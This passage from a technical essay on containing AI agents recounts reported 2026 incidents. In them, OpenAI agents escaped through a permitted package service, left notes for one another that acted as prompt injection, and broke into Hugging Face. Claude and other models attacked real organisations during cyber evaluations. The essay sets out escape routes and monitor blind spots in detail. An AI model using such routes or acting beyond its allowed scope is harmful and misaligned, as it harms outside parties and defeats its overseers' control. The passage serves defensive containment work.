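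The two approaches could be combined. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving Airlock's policy checks, keys and log onto a data processing unit, provided that the agent cannot bypass it. The unit's firmware and administrators would then have to be trustworthy. Each design protects the supervisor with a smaller or more remote component, but that component must still be trusted.

### What Airlock does not cover

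Airlock enforces whatever policy the user writes, including a mistaken one. OpenShell can check a proposed policy with a policy prover, which uses formal logic to determine whether the permissions stay within limits set by an operator, though this does not help if those limits are wrong. NVIDIA tested how OpenShell handles policy changes by running twelve sessions, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, in which agents tried to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This is encouraging, but OpenShell may have rejected it only because the proposal was malformed.

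Some covert channels remain. The workload VM still contacts the host when it reads or changes certain device settings, and it could encode data in the values or timing of those contacts. It could also signal by varying its load on the processor, as Lampson described in 1973. A hostile host could read the data and send it over its own network connection. With the board's generation of interrupt hardware, the host can also see that one VM is signalling the other, though not what they exchange. Abdollahi and colleagues expect newer Arm hardware to hide this.

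Airlock does not prevent denial of service either, because the host decides when both machines run and can stop them at any time. It also does not guarantee protection against physical attacks on the computer.

An agent could try to misuse authorised services, which is a more practical gap because it does not require breaking any part of Airlock. For example, Airlock cannot prevent transitive access through a package registry that the policy allows.

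## OpenAI's research sandboxes: a permitted service became a route out

In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI reached the internet through a package service that their sandboxes were allowed to use, and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

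### The design before July 2026

OpenAI ran training and test jobs in a system that gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company controlled network access separately from the container, and the rules varied by job. It intended some runs to have no internet access, while others could install packages or do limited browsing.

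Installing a package normally means contacting a public registry, as in the example job. OpenAI did not want its containers to do this, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Containers asked Artifactory for packages, and Artifactory fetched them from the public registries and kept copies. Some jobs could also read web pages through another internal service, WebCache, which applied central rules.

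OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" in its first public account of the incident. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but Artifactory could reach it. Many runs also shared an Artifactory credential that let them store files there as well as fetch packages.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give this sequence:

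- **8 May:** An agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get to them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there.
- **12 May:** An agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and Artifactory gradually became a message board.
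- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access.
- **26 June:** Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **4 to 7 July:** The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working. Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw behind it and removed the shared credential from new jobs. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
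- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again through Artifactory and set up a new message board there.
- **9 July:** Two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls refused. It got out through further flaws in Artifactory.
- **10 to 13 July:** Agents found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet. With these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran code on 41 of its production workers and copied four private code repositories.
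- **13 to 19 July:** Agents went back to attacking OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers.
- **19 to 21 July:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

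Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, which says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls OpenAI's explanation plausible but says the public lacks enough detail to verify it. Part of the explanation has already changed. In July, OpenAI said that the agents had moved through its research environment until they reached a computer with internet access, but the August report identifies Artifactory as the main way out.

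### Two permitted connections make a forbidden one

The refused connection on 9 July is this case's best evidence for enforcing limits from outside the agent's virtual machine. The agent had complete control of that machine and still could not connect directly, because OpenAI enforced that restriction elsewhere.

The outbound controls had to let package requests through to Artifactory, and Artifactory had to be able to contact the public registries. Each permission was reasonable by itself, but together they gave the agent transitive access to the internet if it could get Artifactory to send requests on its behalf. Only Artifactory's own code could prevent this, and flaws in that code let a user choose where it sent requests, which made Artifactory a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

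To find such routes, an engineer has to list every service the sandbox may contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. Even when an allowlist has only one entry, if that service can reach the whole internet, the sandbox's isolation depends entirely on the service's code.

Lampson's transitivity rule suggests confining the service as well. A firewall could have limited Artifactory to the registries it needed, so that even an agent that controlled Artifactory could have reached nothing else. There was apparently no such limit, since OpenAI found that agents could use Artifactory to reach arbitrary addresses. A smaller leak would still have remained, because anyone can publish on a public registry. OpenAI could also have stocked the service with packages in advance and given it no internet access, but then an agent could not have installed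 a package that nobody had foreseen, a common need in the sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined.

Agents can also extend the chain through services on the internet. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated job, which had permission to use WebCache, set up a relay on an outside hosting service and used it to reach other sites. In July, an agent used a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal in a similar way. An allowlist that includes any site where strangers can run code therefore gives access to far more than the sites it lists.

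### Notes that outlived the run

Giving every run a new container is meant to stop one run from affecting the next. Tracekit Box discards its virtual machines for the same reason. At OpenAI, files in Artifactory remained after the containers were gone. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to leave notes there, because the shared credential already let them write.

Agents could share discoveries on the message board, so each discovery had to be made only once. According to OpenAI, agents that had found a way onto the internet explained it to others, and some agents began to specialise in looking for flaws or credentials. One agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials for the rest to use.

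The messages also changed how other agents behaved. One agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, and the first agent took this as authorisation. The message was effectively a prompt injection. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part.

OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July, but a new message board appeared within days. The model behind most of the activity had been in training while the first board and the route to the internet existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings and communicating through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made it more likely to use Artifactory as a message board. That tendency remained after the containers and notes were gone. Gaps in a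 sandbox are therefore especially harmful during training, because the model may learn that getting around a restriction is rewarded.

The shared credential made matters worse because the service could not use it to tell runs apart or give each one its own storage, and staff could not revoke it for one run without cutting off the others. Cloudflare's outbound handlers avoid this by using a different credential for each sandbox. The agents' takeover on 26 June also began with OpenAI's shared credential, which a flaw let them exchange for an administrator's. Removing the shared credential did not prevent the second message board, because part of the rebuilt service accepted changes from users who had not logged in.

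### Warnings that did not stop the work

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the break-in at Hugging Face. An internal team saw the message board and the internet access in late May. Responders investigating the alert of 27 June found that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken over the service. But OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of the agents' communication, so they repaired the server and let the tests resume.

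Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls the July repair a "band-aid" in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says that OpenAI rebuilt the service without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's account emphasises flaws that nobody knew about, but if Green is right, poor routine maintenance was also a problem.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This monitoring did not cover the tests in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident and using hindsight to improve the monitors in its investigation. Also, an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the run. In June, staff knew roughly what was happening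 and let it continue.

### What a second layer is worth

OpenAI concludes that no single control is dependable and that each security goal needs several independent controls. A calculation with made-up numbers shows why independence matters.

Suppose that an agent gets past its sandbox once in 100 attempts and past a firewall once in 100 attempts, and that the two failures are unrelated. The chance that one attempt gets past both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Now add a package service that both layers allow, with a flaw that an attempt finds once in 1,000. An attempt succeeds if it either beats both layers or finds the flaw, so its chance of success is:

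1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0011

The chance of an escape is then about 1 in 900. The service fails only a tenth as often as either layer, but it makes an escape eleven times as likely because its failure defeats both layers at once. Adding a third layer would hardly help if that layer also let the service through.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

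| Attempts | Two independent layers | Two layers and a shared service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | More than 99.9% |

ExploitGym produced many attempts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a large budget and a task it cannot solve has plenty of time to look for another way to get the answer. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer.

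The formula assumes that every attempt starts from nothing, which was not true at OpenAI. If an agent gets past the sandbox and leaves instructions that always work, later agents can start at the firewall. Getting past each control takes 100 attempts on average, so the agents need about 200 attempts in total instead of 10,000. OpenAI's claim that agents facing several independent controls "must simultaneously circumvent the full suite" holds only if the agents cannot save their progress against one control while they work on the next.

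A real flaw is also either present or absent, rather than occurring at random on each attempt. Once an agent knows how to exploit it, the exploit usually works until somebody fixes the flaw. Nobody knows the true failure rate of OpenAI's barriers, so the calculation is useful only for comparing designs.

### The redesign

OpenAI based its new design on the assumption that an agent may take over its sandbox, a supporting service or a whole computer. In the technical report, it lists all its measures under the heading "Changes made", but the wording shows that some were only in progress. This was the position on 26 August:

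| Part of the design | Done or already required | In progress or planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandboxes | MicroVMs for all research jobs in the container system | More isolated sandboxes for other jobs that run untrusted code |
| Network access | No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk jobs, with separate controls at sandbox and cluster level | A short list of approved destinations for all research clusters |
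| Control of the boundary | Gateways and separate firewalls, with measures to stop jobs and services from changing their own limits | Wider monitoring for attempts to get around them |
| Shared services | Artifactory removed from the container system | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
| Testing | First assessments, using existing security teams | Regular tests by OpenAI's own models, moving towards continuous simulated attacks |
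| Stopping a run | Staff expected to pause a run if they cannot quickly dismiss a severe alert | Tools to stop every run of a given kind, and an automatic stop if nobody responds |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* states as fact that a compromised job now cannot gain internet access by itself, but OpenAI says only that it built the controls to ensure this.

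The microVMs probably matter less than the network changes, because an agent in a perfect virtual machine could still have used Artifactory to reach the internet. MicroVMs do make it harder for an agent to take over the host, where it could attack other runs or disable controls.

The two levels of network control matter if an agent takes over the host anyway. Sandbox-level controls limit what each virtual machine can contact, but the agent might be able to remove them. Cluster-level controls would still apply to that host's traffic. In July, however, agents gained administrator access to a whole research cluster. An agent with that access could perhaps change the cluster's network rules too, in which case both layers would fail. OpenAI therefore also has to ensure that no one inside the cluster can control the boundary, even from an administrator's account.

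Removing Artifactory closed the main route out, but sandboxes can still reach a similar service. High-risk jobs can use it to get cached internet content, and OpenAI may let other jobs use it to fetch live pages. When it fetches live pages, the sandbox can reach the service and the service can reach the internet, as with Artifactory. Cached copies are safer, especially if the program that answers the sandbox has no internet connection and a separate program collects the pages.

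OpenAI says it had also tested and validated the old sandbox. Those tests evidently missed flaws that the agents later found, which fits Anderson's warning that a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. OpenAI also describes a problem in which several harmless-looking changes to a system combine to open a gap. Continuous testing is more useful there, because an earlier test shows little about a network that engineers have since reconfigured.

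The work was costly and delayed research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

### A name lookup in September

About a month later, OpenAI announced another pause. Green wrote on 30 September that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest internal model the week before, because an agent had used DNS, the system that handles domain name lookups, to reach a chatbot on the internet.

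The DNS lookups that simedw's and Ghosh's designs block are another form of transitive access, because a permitted DNS server may forward them to a server that the domain's owner runs. That server can also send data back in its answer.

The September incident suggests that removing one risky service is not enough, because an agent may find another that engineers take for granted. It does not necessarily mean the redesign failed, because in August some of OpenAI's research jobs were only beginning to resume under the new controls, and others still needed upgrades.

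David Robinson led work on safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his claim that a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent in an incident after the one at Hugging Face. He believes that OpenAI tends to fix safety problems only after they appear, and he recommends the redundancy that engineers build into nuclear plants and aircraft. If his account is right, a mechanism for stopping agents needs the same protection as the network boundary, because an agent might get around it too.

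### Whether sandboxing is enough

One of Green's main concerns is that isolating agents separately does not isolate them as a group. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he compares the events at OpenAI with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A worm made of text would need a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the message on. OpenAI's agents left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, and agents that read them acted differently as a result.

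Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could do the same for different people's personal agents. He also cites OpenAI research showing that models will spread injected prompts that copy themselves, though he says nobody has yet seen this happen outside a laboratory.

This is a serious problem for designs that put each agent in its own sandbox. An operator can make a package cache read-only without losing much. But an assistant that handles email has to read messages from strangers and send messages to others, so its owner cannot block those messages without making the assistant useless. The sandbox could still limit the damage an infected agent did to its own computer.

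Others argue that the incident shows only that OpenAI's sandbox was poor. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of Coder, says that events would have unfolded very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells software for running development environments, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Alderson, who had warned in January about badly configured sandboxes, thought the risk lay with ordinary users and was surprised to see agents escape from leading AI companies.

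Much of the evidence supports them. Many runs shared a credential and could write to the same storage, and the package service had wide internet access. These weaknesses are familiar, and fixing them doesn't require a new kind of technology.

The *TechRadar* article recommends a public scale that scores seven layers of a sandbox separately. A limit scores 1 for strength if a program can ignore it, as with Hermes's proxy variables, 2 if only an operator can change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. The scale would help buyers compare products, but scoring each layer can miss a service that bypasses several of them. OpenAI's old design, for example, could have scored respectably on its network layer because its outbound controls refused direct connections.

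The strongest counterargument is that capable agents will find flaws even in well-configured software. Schneier quotes a test of an off-the-shelf virtual machine that led the tester to call for a reassessment of all the software such agents interact with, as well as the sandbox. At OpenAI, agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used product, and two of the agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox. Mickens draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same events. He wants researchers to build stronger sandboxes, and his group has published a paper on new hardware and software for building them.

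Both sides would reject OpenAI's old design. They disagree mainly about whether a much better one would contain agents, and the incident cannot settle that. A package service with no internet access or shared storage would have closed the routes the agents used, but they might have found others.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) argues that an agent needs containment and also strict authorisation, which limits what it may do at each service and on whose behalf. For Artifactory, that could have meant giving each run a credential that allowed only downloads. This would have prevented the first message board, which agents created without exploiting a flaw, but it would not have been enough to stop the later attacks, in which agents exploited flaws in the service that was supposed to check their permissions.

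Another response is to change the agent's behaviour. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community has largely treated these incidents as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that view and the one common in cybersecurity. OpenAI found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

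That is a large improvement, but it would not replace a barrier. If 1,000 runs would otherwise have attacked the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten. If the agents shared a message board, just one that escaped could tell the others how.

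## Anthropic's outside evaluations: an isolated environment that was not isolated

In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It found that Claude models had also reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents had got out by exploiting flaws in a permitted service, whereas the Claude models used an internet connection that was already open.

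The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company that creates and helps run such tests, had built the environments. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) says that Anthropic told the models in every prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access on, and neither knew.

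### An open route that nobody checked

In one exercise, the agent's container had direct access to the internet. In another, according to Anthropic's longer assessment of 9 September, an internal research model could reach the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, because those machines had their own connections. This is transitive access, but it did not depend on a flaw in the intermediate machines. A tester who checked only the agent's container would probably have missed it.

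Anthropic says that either company could have caught the problem by checking every path to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs during the runs, or reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A firewall around the whole exercise that refused all outgoing traffic by default, like the one in simedw's production setup, would probably have blocked these routes however Irregular had set up the individual machines.

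The models also ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do. The lack of filters made the missing network barrier more serious.

### The harm to outsiders

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September.

| Model | Runs | Harm outside the exercise | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outside party's system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget of text |
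| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company; in one run, also deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

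The package registry removed the malicious package within an hour. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three organisations affected by the July incidents. Neither organisation had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

### Six runs in 141,006

For the July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents across six runs, and those runs made up about 0.004 per cent of the total. There was no barrier in those six runs for Claude to get past, so the percentage is not the failure rate of a good sandbox.

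The figure combines two unknown rates:

harmful runs ÷ runs reviewed = (runs with an open connection ÷ runs reviewed) × (harmful runs ÷ runs with an open connection)

Anthropic has published only the result on the left. If 600 of the reviewed runs had an open connection, six harmful runs would mean that the model attacked outsiders in one of every 100 such runs. If 60,000 runs had one, the rate would be one in 10,000. Neither rate would measure how well a sealed environment resists an agent that tries to leave it.

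Four of the six runs were of the same exercise, and in all four the model attacked the same company, so the six are not independent events. A wrong setting affects every run that uses it, so the number of incidents depends heavily on how often the evaluators ran the misconfigured exercises. The count also includes only runs in which a model broke into somebody's system, and leaves out any in which a model reached the internet but did no harm there.

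The count was also too low, because the AI agent that Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed another set of runs with internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed runs included the incident with Opus 4.6, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about the number of serious cases, but a firewall log would have shown more directly which runs had reached the internet, and someone could have checked it in January.

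### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

Anthropic has asked all outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices of 31 August. It says it follows these practices internally too.

By default, an evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the API the harness uses to call the model, and its keys should stay outside the sandbox, as they do with a credential broker. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation. The API connection can still carry data out, as the flaw in Claude Cowork showed, so a proxy should accept only requests to run the model under the evaluator's account.

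Before the runs begin, the evaluator should have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is risky with a capable model, so Anthropic wants close human supervision, no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

Evaluators should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. This matters for containment because some of the Claude models, like OpenAI's agents, tried other approaches when the intended one was unavailable. The internal research model worked on its assigned target until the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model then searched for the target and ended up on the internet. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command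 to do so failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

A working way to end the task might have prevented some of the harm. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model stopped within four turns of finding its target gone.

The last practice is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope. For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs. When the company tried its new blocking monitors on the incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably. An older monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1 per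 cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions.

Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, though. The same monitor flagged the research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A network alarm avoids this problem in an environment that is supposed to be sealed, because any traffic to a public address is a violation regardless of the model's reasoning.

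### Why a boundary should be an instruction

Anthropic also changed its advice on prompts. Evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

The second sentence describes the environment but doesn't forbid anything. If it is true, the network barrier already blocks access, but if it is false, it can mislead the agent. An agent that has read it and then finds a working website must doubt either the prompt or the website, and if it doubts the website, it can treat a real company as part of the exercise. The instruction applies whether or not the connection is open, so an agent that follows it doesn't need to work out whether a website is real. A monitor can also check the agent's actions against an instruction.

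The prompts also never listed which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site and the name nearly matched its fictional target's.

It is now less clear how much the false statement was to blame. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had arguably been reasonable to think everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew much of this. Its researchers had shown the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the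 evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Still, there is good evidence that explicit limits change what the models do. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with edited text:

| Model | Text added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | None | Stopped in 0% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted scope, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
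| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was an established business | Acted in about 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Acted in about 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | Acted in 0% |

A prohibition had a large effect on Opus 4.7, while proof that the target was real had almost none, which supports writing rules instead of descriptions. But with Mythos 5, the reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. An instruction at the top of the prompt may weaken long before the agent reaches the boundary.

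A larger test of written rules came in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, in which Anthropic gave agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. When the prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that there were six rules, including one to stop and tell someone if the task needed access the agent did not have. With the rules in place, Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of cases.

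The Siren prompts combined an accurate description with rules, so the results cannot show which mattered more. The recent models also often suspected they were being tested. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the rates do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in everyday use, and that Anthropic recommends combining instructions with technical limits on files and networks.

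### When the internet access is deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts in total at a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access deliberately, not by mistake, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters.

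In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, not on a technical barrier.

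Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, nearly 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's first review. Much of that gap probably comes from what each organisation counted. All of AISI's runs had an open connection, and AISI included attempts that failed. The rate also varied greatly by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These figures are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Agents at OpenAI had done this through an internal package service, but these agents used a public website, and AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up.

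AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox protected AISI, as designed, but it did not protect anyone else, because the agents could already reach them through the permitted connection.

Some other causes were the same as in Anthropic's case. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting against people on the internet, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour.

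AISI now plans to use finer network controls for these exercises, monitor them live, and require evaluators to justify internet access each time. If agents need the internet only to download tools, an allowlist or a store of tools prepared in advance would be enough. Evaluations that need the open internet are harder to contain, since a firewall cannot distinguish research from the start of an attack. A proxy that allows reading and blocks posting would stop some of what AISI saw, but it would make the exercises less realistic. Anthropic says it will work with evaluators of its unreleased models to determine whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

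### Who checks a contractor's sandbox

Irregular built the environments in which all four of Anthropic's incidents occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the outlet had already traced breaches at three AI companies to one vendor over the summer, and treats the matter as a problem in the evaluation supply chain.

Meta's case looks much the same. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal environment. ETV Bharat also lists Google among the companies that have reported agents going rogue.

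A shared contractor can spread one mistake to several customers, much as a shared package service can defeat several layers of a sandbox. Hiring a contractor also creates a gap between what the customer assumes and what the contractor builds. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the network, so the claim in the prompt depended on work that Anthropic had not checked. But the broken abort command was in Anthropic's harness, so better work by Irregular would not have fixed it.

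Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible rule for the customer, which chooses to run a model without its usual filters and is best placed to refuse to proceed until it has seen proof of isolation. The contractor should still have to supply that proof. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement from Irregular, which says that more capable models need more carefully controlled testing environments. Irregular plans to publish a white paper.

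Anthropic has also given METR wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the incidents independently. A November METR report on Anthropic covered a different subject, the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Testing the boundary before a run

The following checks are based on Anthropic's practices and the mistakes in these incidents. They assume an exercise that should have no internet access. The testers need their own server and domain name on the public internet to see whether any traffic from the exercise arrives.

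From inside, on every machine in the exercise, including the targets:

1. Try to connect to the testers' server by name and by numeric address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. Every attempt should fail.
2. Look up a unique name in the testers' domain. The lookup should fail, and no query should reach the domain's name server.
3. Try the host computer, the organisation's private network and the address where cloud servers publish credentials. All should be unreachable.
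4. Repeat these attempts with every account and credential that the agent could find during the exercise.
5. Search the agent's environment for real keys, and confirm that the connection to the model's API accepts nothing except requests to run the model.

From outside:

1. Check that the firewall's log shows each attempt and its refusal. Otherwise a broken test program could look like a sealed network.
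2. Run the same tests in a copy of the environment with the connection deliberately open, to confirm that they can detect one.
3. Have someone who did not build the environment compare the live firewall rules and routes with the written design.
4. Check that no company, domain or software package named in the scenario exists in reality or is free for anyone to register.
5. Solve the exercise by the intended route, and confirm that the targets will stay up for longer than the longest run.
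6. Make a forbidden request during a trial run. The monitor should end the run and alert a named person. The agent's own command for giving up should work too.

The customer and the contractor should each sign the results, and the evaluators should repeat the checks whenever anybody changes the environment.

Passing the test shows that the routes the testers tried were closed at the time. The test would have caught the open connections in Anthropic's incidents, which took no ingenuity to find. Anderson's warning about failed attacks still applies, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the environment will contain an agent that can discover new flaws.

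The supervised escape attempts also cannot rule out a small chance of escape. If a model fails to escape in *n* independent attempts, the true chance of escape per attempt could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 failures, that upper limit is 1 per cent, or about ten escapes in 1,000 real runs. This is one reason to test at length, as Anthropic advises for evaluations that run hundreds or thousands of times. The calculation also assumes that the real runs resemble the trial. A newer model, a longer run or a changed firewall rule makes the old result less relevant, so it is worth leaving a small program in the environment that keeps trying to reach the testers' server and stops the evaluation if it succeeds.

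## What isolation costs developers

Isolation can save developers work, because an agent that can do little damage doesn't need somebody to approve each step. Without a sandbox, a cautious harness requires approval for most commands and any file change. A long session can produce hundreds of these requests, and people tend to stop reading them, a problem engineers call approval fatigue.

When Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it said the sandbox had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Much of that drop probably follows from the design, since auto-allow mode approves most sandboxed commands without asking. Anthropic did not say how many people or sessions the figure covered, or how it made the comparison. It also did not report whether staff finished their work sooner or how long they spent configuring the sandbox.

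*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports a similar figure for the code editor Cursor, whose sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two results are hard to compare because one counts prompts and the other counts stops, and each company had its own rules about when agents should ask for permission.

### How carefully people read the prompts

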